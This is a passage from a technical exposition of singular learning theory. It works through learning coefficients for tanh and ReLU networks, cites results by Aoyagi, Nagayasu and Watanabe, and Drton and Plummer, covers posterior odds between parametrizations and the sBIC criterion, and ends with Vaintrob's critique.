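Now let the true function be tanh(x), with every weight between −2 and 2. One hidden unit fits perfectly at a = b = 1 and, because tanh is odd, at a = b = −1. Near a = b = 1, a small change in a moves the output in proportion to tanh(x), and a small change in b moves it in proportion to x·tanh′(x). These functions are independent, so K behaves like a sum of two squares and λ = 1, the classical value for two weights.

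A second unit is not needed, and the network can accommodate it in two ways.

**The spare unit outputs zero.** The first unit computes tanh(x), and the second has a₂ = 0 with any b₂, or b₂ = 0 with any a₂. At a typical b₂, a small a₂ adds a₂·tanh(b₂x), which is linearly independent of the two functions above. K is then a sum of three squares, and the local coefficient is 3/2. Where a₂ and b₂ are both zero, K behaves like the first two squares plus (a₂b₂)². The last term contributes 1/2 with multiplicity 2, so the local coefficient is again 3/2.

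**The network splits the unit into two copies.** Both input weights are 1, and the output weights add up to 1. Put b₁ = 1 + p and b₂ = 1 + q, write T for tanh, and expand in p and q:

f(x) − T(x) = (a₁ + a₂ − 1)·T(x) + (a₁p + a₂q)·x·T′(x) + ½(a₁p² + a₂q²)·x²·T″(x) + …

Let s = a₁ + a₂ − 1, t = a₁p + a₂q and u = p − q. These three, together with a₁, are valid coordinates near the split. When s and t are zero, a₁p² + a₂q² equals a₁a₂u². Nonzero s and t add only terms that are small compared with s and t themselves, and the later terms of the expansion are at most of order u³. Since T, xT′ and x²T″ are independent functions, we get, up to constant factors,

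K ~ s² + t² + u⁴

The addition rule gives λ = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 5/4, with m = 1. The coordinate a₁ runs along the line of perfect fits, so it adds nothing to λ.

The u⁴ term gives this solution a lower learning coefficient than the solution with a switched-off unit. Suppose both output weights are 1/2. Moving the input weights from 1 and 1 to 1.1 and 0.9 changes the output by less than 0.004 at every x, because the effects of the two copies cancel to first order. Nothing cancels the effect of changing a switched-off unit's output weight from 0 to 0.1. The calculation uses the second derivative of tanh, so it does not carry over to ReLU units.

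On the line where a₂ = 0 and b₂ varies, only the first unit contributes to the output, and the local coefficient is 3/2 at a typical b₂. This line crosses the line of split units at b₂ = 1. There a₁a₂u² becomes a₂u² to leading order, so K behaves like s² + t² + a₂²u⁴, and the monomial rule gives 1 + 1/4 = 5/4 again. No other perfect fit has a lower coefficient, so the global coefficient of tanh(x) is 5/4 at width 2, compared with 1 at width 1. The two added weights raise the coefficient by 1/4, whereas the classical count would raise it by 1.

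The quartic term in Kurumadani's mixture of two binomials arises in the same way, because two equal components stand in for one.

### More spare units

With several spare units, we can again place them all near b = 0 or make them all copies of the unit that computes tanh(x). Aoyagi (2008), in *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory*, proves an exact formula for one input that covers every such arrangement, and these are the values it gives:

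| Spare units | λ with spare units near b = 0 | λ with spare units as copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3/2 | 5/4 |
| 2 | 5/3 | 3/2 |
| 3 | 11/6 | 5/3 |
| 4 | 2 | 11/6 |
| 9 | 5/2 | 5/2 |
| 10 | 18/7 ≈ 2.57 | 13/5 = 2.6 |

With up to nine spare units, copying gives a coefficient no larger than keeping them near b = 0. With ten or more, keeping them near b = 0 gives the smaller coefficient. Splitting the spare units between the two places never lowers the coefficient further, because in both columns each additional unit adds no more than the one before it. The global coefficient is the smaller number in each row.

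The switch comes from how many spare units each condition uses. Near b = 0 the conditions use 1, 3, 5, 7, … units, as before. For copies they use 2, 3, 4, 5, …, with no one-unit condition, because moving a copy's input weight has the same first-order effect as moving the original's, and that effect is already counted. With few spare units, the lack of a one-unit condition keeps λ down. With many, the even powers matter more, since tanh has them near b = 1 but not near b = 0. The first three conditions use nine units in both cases, because 2 + 3 + 4 = 1 + 3 + 5, and the two columns agree at nine spare units.

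The number of spare units at which the network switches from copies to units at zero depends on the activation and the number of outputs. Kurumadani finds that a tanh network with four outputs switches after seven spare units. For swish with one output, the upper bound on the coefficient for copies is no higher than the upper bound for units at zero, up to 17 spare units. For eˣ − 1 the switch never happens, because its series at zero also has every power, and the contributions to the coefficient there start at 1.

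### Several inputs and outputs

The network computes the zero function when the row of output weights, multiplied by a matrix whose row h contains b_h, b_h³, b_h⁵ and so on, gives zero. A matrix with successive powers of one number in each row is a Vandermonde matrix, so Aoyagi calls the places where such a product vanishes Vandermonde matrix type singularities. With several outputs, the output weights also form a matrix. With several inputs, the columns contain products of input weights of odd total degree. Each unit of the true function adds a row with fixed entries. Mixtures of normal distributions lead to the same problem with all powers instead of only odd ones, so an exact result for these singularities applies to both kinds of model.

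The first theorem in Aoyagi's 2008 paper holds for any number of inputs and outputs. If hidden units are grouped so that those in each group have the same input weights up to sign, with the units at zero in their own group, the local coefficient is the sum of the groups' coefficients. Aoyagi interprets this as a network learning each unit of the true function independently. For tanh(x) at width 2, the solution with two copies of the true unit has one group and a coefficient of 5/4, while the solution with one true unit and one unit at zero has two groups and a coefficient of 1 + 1/2.

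Exact values are known for one input and any number of outputs, hidden units and true units. For several inputs, they are known for small networks. Aoyagi's 2019 paper gives λ for the zero function with one to four hidden units and any numbers of inputs and outputs. One tanh unit with N inputs and M outputs has λ = min(M, N)/2. For two tanh units, her formula reduces to the smallest of M, N and (2N + M − 1)/3. The third is the smallest only when M = N, where it equals N − 1/3. The linear network of the same shape has λ = N − 1/2 by the two-matrix formula, so putting tanh between the layers raises the coefficient by 1/6 for every N.

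For two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, the formula gives 5/3, compared with 3/2 for the linear network, so the scaling argument has to change. Let all four input weights be of size β = ε^(1/3), so that every cubic term is at most of order ε. If the two units have input weights in unrelated directions, all four output weights must be of order β², and the volume is β⁴·β⁸ = ε⁴, which gives only λ ≤ 2. Now let the second unit's input weights be parallel to the first's to within β³, which has probability β² among weights of size β. Each output then imposes a single condition on its two output weights, with probability β², so the volume is β⁴·β²·β⁴ = β¹⁰ = ε^(10/3). Halving the exponent gives 5/3.

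Kurumadani's general rule gives λ ≤ 2 for the same network because its proof examines only input weights in general position, which excludes this region. He points out this gap for linear activations. For the zero map with d inputs, d hidden units and d outputs, the rule gives d²/2, but the exact value is about 3d²/8. The tanh example shows that the gap can also occur with a nonlinear activation.

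For two or more inputs and more than four hidden units, there are upper bounds but no general exact formula. Aoyagi named such a formula as a future aim in 2019, and Kurumadani's 2026 paper still gives bounds. The bounds cover nearly any non-polynomial analytic activation, as long as the functions that the weights produce are independent on the inputs. Biases can violate this condition because a bias acts like an extra input that always equals 1. The products x₁ and x₁·1² are then the same function, but the rule counts them as two. Kurumadani's rule covers general polynomial activations only when the true function is zero. He leaves networks with more than one hidden layer of nonlinear units to future work.

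## How does it change in small ReLU networks?

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs max(0, z) for an input z. In a network with one input x, a hidden unit with input weight b, bias c and output weight a adds a·max(0, bx + c) to the output. This function is zero on one side of x = −c/b and a straight line on the other, so it has a kink at that point. If the kink lies outside the range of the data, the unit is either a straight line on all the data or zero on all of it. A unit that outputs zero on all the data is called dead.

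Dead units are common under an ordinary prior. Suppose the inputs range from −1 to 1, and b and c have the same uniform prior, symmetric around zero. The unit is dead when c < −|b|, which has probability 1/4. It is on for every input with probability 1/4, and its kink falls inside the input range with probability 1/2. A tanh unit has no such state, because tanh(bx + c) is zero on a whole interval only if b and c are both zero. Shirodkar uses the term "node-death" for a unit whose incoming and outgoing weights have all shrunk to zero, but a dead ReLU unit can have large weights on both sides.

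### Why λ has to come from the volume law

The kinks in ReLU make the average extra loss K non-analytic. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* gives an example in which the true function is max(0, x) and the model max(0, x − b) has the single weight b. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, K is b²/4 − b³/6 when b is positive and b²/4 − b³/12 when b is negative. The third derivative jumps at b = 0, so no power series matches K on both sides. The same paper shows that the matrix of second derivatives of K is degenerate at every perfect fit of a nontrivial ReLU network, because scaling a unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged. The classical approximation therefore never applies, since it divides by the determinant of this matrix, which is zero.

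The volume law can still define λ. In the example, K lies between two constant multiples of b² near zero, so λ = 1/2. The upper bound on the average free energy also still holds, because it doesn't require smoothness. *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2023) starts from the inequality that the average free energy is at most n times the average loss of the true function, minus the logarithm of the prior average of exp(−nK). This prior average is at least V(1/n)/e, so if the volume exponent is λ, the average penalty is at most about λ log n. In Watanabe's theory, only the matching lower bound relies on an analytic K.

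### The zero function

Take a single unit without a bias, a·max(0, bx), with inputs between 0 and 1 and both weights uniform between −1 and 1. For every negative b the unit is dead, so half of the prior fits the zero function exactly. For positive b the output is abx, as in the linear network. The share of the prior whose slope is within ε of zero is therefore

½ + ½·ε·(1 + log 1/ε)

For the ReLU unit, the share approaches 1/2 as ε shrinks, so λ = 0. The linear and tanh versions both have λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At ε = 0.01, the share is 0.53 for the ReLU unit and 0.056 for the linear one. If the zero function generates the data, the ReLU network's free energy exceeds that function's by at most log 2 (about 0.69), for any data set of any size.

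In an analytic network, K cannot vanish on a set of positive volume unless it vanishes everywhere, which would mean the network can compute only the true function.

Other results for analytic losses can fail too. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* proves that, for analytic losses, the rank of the matrix of second derivatives is at most 2λ. At a = 1 and b = 0, K grows quadratically as b increases, so λ would be at least 1/2 in an analytic model. But K is zero for all negative b, so half of every small neighbourhood fits perfectly and the local coefficient is 0.

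The result depends on the inputs. If they take both signs, a unit without a bias gives a nonzero output on some of them unless a or b is zero. K is then within constant factors of a²b², and λ returns to 1/2 with m = 2. Adding a bias makes dead units possible again, and λ is 0 as long as the inputs are bounded. With normally distributed inputs, a unit with a negative bias c can still switch on when b is nonzero, but the probability falls extremely fast as |b| shrinks. K drops below δ once |b| is less than roughly |c|/√(2 log 1/δ), so the volume shrinks like 1/√(log 1/δ), which is slower than any power of δ. λ is still 0, but no whole number m fits the volume law.

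In wider networks, λ = 0 can be irrelevant at realistic sample sizes. With H units and positive inputs, all units are dead with probability 2^(−H). The other weight settings behave like a linear network, and the share of them whose functions are within ε of zero is roughly proportional to ε. With ten units, the dead share is about 0.001, and the two shares are equal when ε is about 0.0009, which corresponds to about a million data points. With 100 units, they are equal at about 10⁵⁹ data points. Below these sample sizes, the free energy grows as though λ were 1/2.

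### A function with one kink

Now let the true function be max(0, x − t), with inputs spread over −1 to 1, the kink t strictly inside this range, and weights between −2 and 2. One unit with a bias, a·max(0, bx + c), fits at a = b = 1 and c = −t. For positive b, its output is p·max(0, x − s), with slope p = ab and kink s = −c/b. Small errors in p and s change the output in two independent ways, so K behaves like a sum of two squares, and λ = 1 with m = 1. The third weight doesn't affect λ because multiplying b and c by a positive constant and dividing a by it leaves the output unchanged.

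With a second unit, there are three ways to fit the same function:

| Second unit | Local coefficient |
|---|---|
| Dead | 1 |
| Responds to some inputs, but has output weight zero | 3/2 |
| Shares the kink and the slope with the first unit | 4/3 |

A dead unit stays dead under small changes to its weights, and its output weight can take any value, so it adds nothing to K. The global coefficient therefore stays at 1. It cannot be lower, because every perfect fit must match both the slope and the position of the kink, and each contributes 1/2. The second unit is dead with prior probability 1/4, so the two-unit network's free energy is at most log 4 (about 1.4) above that of the one-unit network on any data set.

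If the units share the kink, let their slopes be p₁ and p₂ and their kinks s₁ and s₂. To the right of both kinks, the output is a line, and it is correct when p₁ + p₂ = 1 and p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ = t. This leaves the distance between the kinks, u = s₁ − s₂. When both units have slope 1/2 and kinks at t − h and t + h, the output differs from the true function by a triangle of height h/2 and width 2h. The squared error adds up to h³/6. K therefore behaves like

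(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ − t)² + |u|³

and λ = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 4/3.

In the tanh network, the corresponding term was the fourth power of u, and splitting gave a coefficient of 5/4. Moving two ReLU copies apart causes a larger error on a short stretch of inputs. With h = 0.1, the error reaches 0.05 at the kink, while for tanh it stays below 0.004 everywhere. Splitting therefore raises the loss more for ReLU, but it isn't necessary there, so a spare unit leaves the ReLU network's global coefficient at 1. At a million data points, the extra 1/4 in the tanh network adds about 3.5 to the leading term of the free energy, and this amount grows with n.

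### Cutting the inputs into regions

Aoyagi proves a general formula for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and any number of inputs and outputs. The method uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear, up to a constant, wherever no unit switches on or off.

1. Remove the dead units.
2. Cut the input space into regions according to which hidden units are on, and write K as the sum of the losses on the regions.
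3. On each region, replace the loss with the squared errors in the coefficients of the linear map, as for a polynomial network.
4. Sort the hidden units into groups that switch on for the same inputs. Comparing two regions isolates the contribution of the group that is on in only one of them.
5. Add up the groups' coefficients.

Each group contributes the learning coefficient of a two-matrix linear network whose hidden width is the number of units in the group. The linear network's input width is one larger than the ReLU network's, because the bias acts as an extra input. The multiplicities combine as in the addition rule.

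For the function with one kink, the network has one live unit, two inputs including the bias, one output and a map of rank one. The linear formula gives 1·(2 + 1 − 1)/2 = 1, which matches the direct calculation. A spare unit that responds to some inputs but has output weight zero forms its own group. Its map is zero, so it adds 1/2, for a total of 3/2, as in the table above.

Aoyagi's own example of a dead unit has two nonnegative inputs and computes

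max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂ − 1)

The second unit never switches on. If the data lie on both sides of the line x₁ + x₂ = 2, the formula gives λ = 1·(3 + 1 − 1)/2 = 3/2 for the remaining unit. The network has eight weights, so the classical value would be 4. More generally, if the true function is built from r units with different boundaries inside the data, M inputs and N outputs, then λ = r(M + N)/2 at a fit where any extra units never switch on. Each of the r units has M + N + 1 weights, but scaling its input weights and bias up and its output weights down by the same factor leaves the function unchanged, so only M + N of them count.

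The formula can be wrong when several units share a kink inside the data. For two such units it gives 1·(2 + 1 − 1)/2 = 1, but the volume calculation above gave 4/3. A linear network can divide a line between two units with different offsets without any error, so the formula treats the distance u between the kinks as free. In the ReLU network, separating the kinks makes the output wrong on the strip of inputs between them. The proof misses this strip because it keeps only regions with positive volume, and the strip has no width at the perfect fit. The global coefficient of the one-kink function is still 1 because of the dead unit.

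An extra ReLU layer need not lower λ, as the function with one kink shows. To the right of the kink, a deeper network must still produce a line with the right slope and offset, so λ remains at least 1. A network with two hidden layers of one unit each has λ = 1 when the first unit is on for every input and the second makes the kink. In her conclusion, Aoyagi describes the coefficients of ReLU networks as equivalent to those of linear networks and repeats her earlier finding that λ falls as layers are added, but the theorem covers only one hidden layer and the earlier finding concerns linear networks.

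### Networks larger than the true network

No exact formula covers deep ReLU networks, but Nagayasu and Watanabe prove an upper bound. They assume that a ReLU network generates the data, with unit Gaussian noise, and that the network that learns from the data is at least as deep. Each of its layers must be at least as wide as the corresponding layer of the true network, and any extra layers must be at least as wide as the true network's last hidden layer. If the inputs are bounded or nonnegative, the average free energy is then at most

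n × (average loss of the true function) + (d*/2)·log n + C

where d* is the number of weights and biases in the true network. The coefficient of log n does not depend on the size of the learning network.

The proof picks out a region of weight settings that fit well and calculates its volume. The weights that do the work of the true network must lie within about 1/√n of their target values, and each contributes a factor of 1/√n to the volume. The other weights can range over fixed intervals, for two reasons:

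- Spare units are dead. From the second hidden layer on, all incoming signals are nonnegative, so a unit with negative weights and a negative bias never switches on.
- Spare layers pass the signal on. If their live units have nonnegative weights and positive biases, these units are always on and the layer is linear. The last layer can undo this linear map, so the weights in the spare layers don't need precise values.

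Spare units in the first hidden layer receive the raw inputs, which can have either sign. If the inputs are bounded, a sufficiently negative bias switches the unit off. Otherwise, the proof requires the spare units' outgoing weights to be near zero, which adds half the number of those weights to the bound. This condition is stronger than necessary for normally distributed inputs. As with the zero function, shrinking a spare unit's input weights to about 1/√(log n) makes its output negligible and adds only a multiple of log log n to the free energy.

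Suppose the true network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, for a total of 25 weights and biases. The learning network has five hidden layers of 100 units each, for a total of 40,801. The classical coefficient is about 20,400, but the upper bound on the learning coefficient is 12.5 for bounded inputs and 12.5 + 3·97/2 = 158 for unbounded inputs.

The bound is not exact. Each of the six hidden units in the true network can be rescaled without changing the function, and accounting for this lowers the bound from 12.5 to 9.5. The bound is too high for the one-kink function for the same reason. Nagayasu and Watanabe's networks include an output bias, so the true network has four weights and the bound is 2. The function has only three free quantities (slope, kink and offset), and λ = 3/2.

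The constant C does not grow with n, but it grows with the size of the learning network. In the example, the region used in the proof requires about 39,500 weights of dead units to have a particular sign. Under a symmetric prior, this requirement alone adds more than 27,000 to C, while 12.5·log n is about 173 at a million data points. Other regions of weights may fit nearly as well and make the true free energy much lower, but the theorem does not show this.

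Nagayasu and Watanabe also relax the assumption that a ReLU network generates the data. The inequality still holds if some weight setting approximates the true function so closely that its extra loss is small compared with 1/n.

### Skip connections

Each layer of a convolutional network slides small filters over an image, using the same filter weights at every position. A skip connection adds the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. *Free energy of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network with Skip Connection* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2023) extends the method to ReLU networks with 3×3 filters, bounded inputs and a classification output. With skip connections, the coefficient of log n is again at most half the number of weights and biases in the true network. Without them, each unnecessary convolutional layer adds (9H² + H)/2 to the bound, where H is the number of filters in the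 true network's last convolutional layer.

The difference arises because an unnecessary layer with a skip connection can switch off, and the signal passes around it. Without a skip connection, the signal has to pass through the filters. The proof fixes every filter weight so that each pixel is copied, because later layers cannot in general undo a blur over neighbouring pixels. Not all of these weights need to be fixed. The weights at the centre of each filter only mix channels at the same pixel, and the fully connected layers that follow can undo this mixing and the biases. Only the eight surrounding weights for each pair of channels have to be near zero, which lowers the added term to 4H². Both expressions are upper bounds, so they do not prove that λ itself rises with depth when there are no skip connections.

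Nagayasu and Watanabe tested the bounds on simulated 4×4 images in two classes. They trained a small network with one convolution and two filters, used it to generate labels, and then sampled from the posteriors of networks with four filters and one to three convolutions. If λ/n is the expected extra loss, then n times the test error estimates λ. These are the averages over ten runs, with standard errors in brackets:

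| Learning network | n × test error | Upper bound | Half the parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 convolution | 16.0 (1.9) | 13 | 25 |
| 2 convolutions, no skip | 10.0 (0.9) | 32 | 99 |
| 3 convolutions, no skip | 58.4 (2.3) | 51 | 173 |
| 2 convolutions, skip | 11.4 (2.3) | 13 | 99 |
| 3 convolutions, skip | 15.6 (1.2) | 13 | 173 |

All the values lie below half the parameter count, and those for networks with skip connections stay roughly constant as depth increases. But three of the five exceed the theoretical upper bound, and without skip connections the error falls before it rises. Nagayasu and Watanabe attribute the deviations to sampling that had not converged, so the experiment only weakly supports the bounds.

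Nagayasu's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Generalization Analysis on dependency of Model Complexity in Bayesian Deep Neural Network*, restates both theorems and corrects a sentence in the earlier paper's introduction that swapped the results with and without skip connections.

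## How does the parametrization change which solution the posterior favours?

A Bayesian who is unsure which of two architectures to use can give each a prior probability and update on the data. The posterior odds of the second model against the first are the prior odds times the ratio of the data's probability under the second model to its probability under the first. If both models contain the true function, the free energy formula implies that this ratio scales as n^(λ₁ − λ₂)·(log n)^(m₂ − m₁).

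### Odds between two architectures

Take one 4×4 matrix and a product of four 4×4 matrices, which can compute the same linear maps. The values of λ and m from the section on further linear layers give these rates:

| Rank of the true map | λ, one matrix | λ, four matrices | Growth of the odds for four matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 | n³ |
| 1 | 8 | 6.5 | n^1.5 · (log n)³ |
| 2 | 8 | 7.5 | n^0.5 · (log n)⁴ |
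| 3 | 8 | 8 | (log n)³ |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | none |

If the true function is the zero map, ten times as much data multiplies the odds for the deep network by 1,000. If it is a map of rank one, the factor is about 32, ignoring logarithmic terms.

At full rank the odds stop growing, but they may still be uneven. In the earlier example with the true function y = x, a single weight put 1.44 times as much prior probability near the true slope as a product of two weights did, so for large n the odds favour the single weight by that factor. Each prior's total probability is one, so a parametrization that puts more probability near simple maps must put less elsewhere.

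### Two solutions in one model

The same effect decides between solutions inside a single model, including solutions that the data cannot tell apart. Consider this family of functions, constructed for the purpose:

f_c(x) = c(1 − c)·x + c·max(0, −x)

For x ≥ 0 this is c(1 − c)·x, and for negative x it is c²·|x|. Suppose every training input is nonnegative and has a true output of zero. Then c = 0, which gives the zero function, and c = 1, which gives max(0, −x), both fit the data perfectly. The two functions differ only on negative inputs.

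Every weight has a uniform prior between −2 and 2. With unit noise and a mean squared input of 1, K = ½c²(1 − c)². The posterior mass of each solution is the integral of exp(−nK) over the weights near it. This integral uses the average loss, and sampling noise changes the odds by a factor that does not grow with n.

With **c = θ**, the integral near c = 0 is ∫exp(−nθ²/2)dθ = √(2π/n). K has the same value at c and 1 − c, so the integral near c = 1 is the same, and the two solutions have even odds at every n.

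**c = θ³.** Near θ = 0, K is close to ½θ⁶, and the integral is

∫exp(−nθ⁶/2)dθ = 2·Γ(7/6)·(2/n)^(1/6) ≈ 1.86·(2/n)^(1/6)

Near θ = 1, c changes three times as fast as θ, so the integral is ⅓·√(2π/n). The odds for the zero function are its integral divided by this one, about 2.49·n^(1/3). The exponent 1/3 is the difference between the local learning coefficients, 1/2 − 1/6.

If instead 1 − c = θ³, then c = 1 corresponds to θ = 0, and the same integrals give the same odds in favour of max(0, −x).

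**c = w₁w₂.** The prior density of c is again (1/8)·log(4/|c|). Near c = 0 the likelihood restricts c to a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√n, and the average of log(1/|c|) under that distribution is ½·log n + 0.635. Near c = 1 the density is (1/8)·log 4. The odds are therefore

(log 4 + 0.635 + ½·log n) / log 4 ≈ 1.46 + 0.36·log n

For L separate weights, the density is proportional to the (L − 1)th power of log(2^L/|c|), and the odds grow like (log n)^(L−1).

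| Parametrization | Odds for the zero function, n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| c = θ | 1 | 1 |
| c = w₁w₂ | 4 | 6 |
| c = w₁w₂w₃ | 9 | 22 |
| c = w₁w₂w₃w₄w₅ | 26 | 109 |
| c = θ³ | 25 | 250 |
| 1 − c = θ³ | 1/25 | 1/250 |

At 1,000 data points, the product of five weights favours the zero function as strongly as θ³ does, although both of the product's solutions have a local coefficient of 1/2. θ³ favours it more strongly only with more data, because its odds grow as a power of n. As in the deep linear networks, the power of log n overstates the effect at realistic n. Between the two columns, (log n)⁴ rises 16-fold, but the product's odds rise only fourfold.

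The parametrization changes what the model predicts on new inputs. At x = −1 the function's value is c², so its posterior average is close to the posterior probability of the solution c = 1. With the same 1,000 data points, none of which bear on the value at x = −1, this average is about 0.04 for c = θ³, 0.5 for c = θ and 0.96 for 1 − c = θ³.

### When the simpler solution fits slightly worse

The posterior can also favour a solution with a lower coefficient and a slightly worse fit, but only for a limited amount of data, because the effect of a difference in average loss grows in proportion to n and that of a difference in λ only in proportion to log n. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) describes this as a competition between a loss term and a complexity term.

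To see it in the example, let the true function be max(0, −x) and let one training input in 1,000 be negative, with the same mean square as the others. The zero function is now wrong on those inputs, and its average extra loss is 0.0005. It is still a local minimum of the loss, because the output c²·|x| does not change to first order at c = 0. With c = θ³, the odds for the zero function become about

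2.49 · n^(1/3) · e^(−n/2000)

The posterior odds in favour of the zero function, which is the wrong one, rise to 16 to 1 at about n = 670 data points. They fall back to even at about 7,800 points, when the data contain about eight negative inputs, and at 20,000 they are 325 to 1 against it. With c = θ the odds are e^(−n/2000), so the zero function is never ahead, and at 7,800 points the posterior favours the true function by 49 to 1.

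*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) defines the critical sample size as the number of data points at which the posterior jumps from favouring one solution to favouring another. In a real sample, the jump can come well before or after the calculated size. With eight informative inputs, noise shifts the log odds by about 2.8 in either direction, compared with an average effect of 3.9. According to *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024), such jumps make it hard to judge whether a learning process is working properly.

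### Choosing a rank when the penalty depends on the rank

The learning coefficient λ depends on the true function. We knew that function in these comparisons, but a statistician choosing between models usually doesn't. In reduced-rank regression, for example, someone who wants to know how many hidden units the data support needs λ for each width, but λ depends on the true rank, which they don't know.

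The common practice is to use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) and to count as parameters the dimension of the set of maps the model can compute. With 3 inputs and 5 outputs, the coefficient of log n is then i(8 − i)/2 for hidden width i. Drton and Plummer point out that this penalizes wide models too heavily whenever the true rank is lower than the width. The last four columns below subtract their values of λ from the BIC coefficient:

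| Hidden width i | BIC coefficient | Excess if true rank is 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 2 | 0 | | |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | |
| 3 | 7.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Estimating the rank first and then using its λ does not work well, because λ jumps when the rank changes, while the data near such a jump look almost the same on both sides. Averaging λ over the posterior within one model fails too. Nearly all matrices in a model of width i have rank exactly i, so the average just returns the BIC coefficient. Drton and Plummer instead average over the smaller models as well, in a criterion they call sBIC:

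1. For each width i and each possible true rank j up to i, take the highest likelihood that the model of width i can reach and multiply it by (log n)^(m−1)/n^λ, with the λ and m for that i and j. Call the result L_ij.
2. Define the score S_i of model i as the average of the L_ij over j, where the weight of rank j is the score S_j of the model with width j.
3. Start with the smallest model, whose score is simply L_00. For each larger model, S_i appears on both sides of its own definition. This gives a quadratic equation, which has exactly one positive solution.

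The criterion picks the model with the highest score.

For example, let n = 1,000 and suppose the data clearly show one direction, so that rank 0 is out of the question. Suppose a second hidden unit raises the maximum log-likelihood by 12. Measure scores in units of S₁. Then L₂₂ = e¹²/n^2.5 ≈ 0.005 and L₂₁ = e¹²/n ≈ 163, and the definition of S₂ becomes

S₂ = (163 + 0.005·S₂)/(1 + S₂)

which gives S₂ ≈ 12.3. So sBIC prefers two hidden units by about 12 to 1, while BIC prefers one by about 190 to 1. In general sBIC accepts the second unit here once the log-likelihood rises by log(2n) = 7.6, and BIC only once it rises by 2.5·log n = 17.3.

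The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions, and a direction with singular value s raises the log-likelihood by about ns²/2. At 1,000 points, these thresholds mean that sBIC detects a second direction when s is above roughly 0.12, and BIC detects one when s is above about 0.19.

Drton and Plummer tested BIC and sBIC on simulated maps with 15 inputs, 10 outputs and rank 5, whose singular values were 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. With 300 data points, sBIC found rank 5 in the vast majority of 200 simulations, while BIC chose 3 or 4 in nearly all. The fifth direction raises the log-likelihood by about 24 and fitting noise adds about 9, for a total of about 33. This is less than BIC's penalty for the step from rank 4 to rank 5, which is 8·log 300 ≈ 46. But if the true rank is 4, the correct difference in λ is only 3, which makes the penalty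 about 17. With 1,000 points, the fifth direction contributes at least 80 and BIC's penalty is about 55, and each criterion chose the wrong rank in only two simulations.

Drton and Plummer prove, under conditions that reduced-rank regression meets, that sBIC picks the smallest true model with probability tending to one. This result alone gives little reason to use the exact λ values, since BIC also has this property and sBIC would keep it if λ were replaced by other correctly ordered numbers. Their second result, that sBIC stays within a bounded distance of the log of the probability a true model gives to the data, does require the correct λ and m. They obtained the equations for the scores by a heuristic argument rather than a derivation.

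Liu and Suzuki object that the criterion needs a maximum-likelihood fit, which may not exist or may be hard to find in a singular model, and that exact learning coefficients are known for only a few models. Their alternative replaces the loss of the best fit with the loss of the posterior-averaged predictions and keeps the penalty λ·log n. If λ is unknown, they estimate it by sampling, and the error shrinks only like 1/√(log n).

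### How much data the formulas need

In small models, the theoretical growth rates can appear at small sample sizes. Drton and Plummer simulated a mixture of two normal distributions with three parameters, for which the classical coefficient is 3/2. They drew 200 data sets at each of six sizes from 50 to 100 and calculated the probability that the model gives to each. The slope against log n gave λ = 0.81 when the data came from a single normal distribution (theoretical value 3/4) and 1.49 when they came from two clearly separated components (theoretical value 3/2).

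But the bounded term can still decide a comparison at such sizes. Factor analysis explains correlations between variables by a few hidden factors. Drton and Plummer, for example, quote published posterior probabilities from a factor analysis of 143 observations of six exchange rates, in which two slightly different priors gave odds of about 7 to 1 and 49 to 1 for two factors over three. The wide ReLU networks of the previous section are a more extreme case.

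The bounded term can also hide the effect of a nearby singularity. If the true slope is 0.0001 instead of zero and the prior on the weights is uniform between −1 and 1, then λ = 1/2 for both c = θ and c = θ³, so by the formula the odds between them do not grow. But until n approaches 10⁸, the slope is practically indistinguishable from zero, and the odds for θ³ grow like n^(1/3). They then level off at about 155, the ratio of the prior densities at a slope of 0.0001. The coefficient for θ³ jumps from 1/6 to 1/2 as soon as the slope leaves zero, while the free energy at any given n changes gradually.

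The researcher Dmitry Vaintrob centres his criticism on this problem in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (SLT stands for singular learning theory). He accepts that the theory is exact for a fixed network as n goes to infinity. His first objection is that networks have so many parameters that the neglected terms can be huge at realistic n. In the worst case, the amount of data needed to guarantee the prediction grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. His second objection is that the predictions require exact singularities. Almost any small change to the loss removes these, such as the change that arises when the network can only approximate the true function. The exceptions are redundancies built into the architecture, such as rescaling w₁ and w₂ in opposite directions in the slope example, which remains a redundancy at every true slope.

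Vaintrob's main example is the two-matrix linear network. The learning coefficient formula for a true map of rank r is useful when some singular values are large enough for the data to resolve and the rest are too small to detect. A 4×4 map with singular values 1, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001 has full rank, but for sample sizes n well above 1 and well below a million, its free energy grows as it would for rank one. He reports that most singular values of weight matrices in real networks instead roughly follow a power law i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5.

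The formula counts the first i directions as resolved and the others as zero, which requires n to be far above 1/s_i² and far below 1/s_(i+1)². For a power law, the ratio of the second limit to the first is ((i + 1)/i)^(2α). With α = 0.5, the ratio is 2 at i = 1 and falls to about 1.1 at i = 10, so no n meets both conditions. Vaintrob concludes that the singular prediction fails even to leading order for such matrices, though he leaves out most of the calculation.

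His other example is a network that learns addition modulo a whole number. He cites a mean-field analysis, a method from physics that treats each neuron's weights as independent draws from one distribution. In this analysis, the free energy grows with the number of neurons, and its leading term is a numerical integral rather than a rational coefficient times log n. He says that experiments confirm the predictions, and that in an idealized version the predictions hold for any n smaller than an exponential function of the number of neurons.

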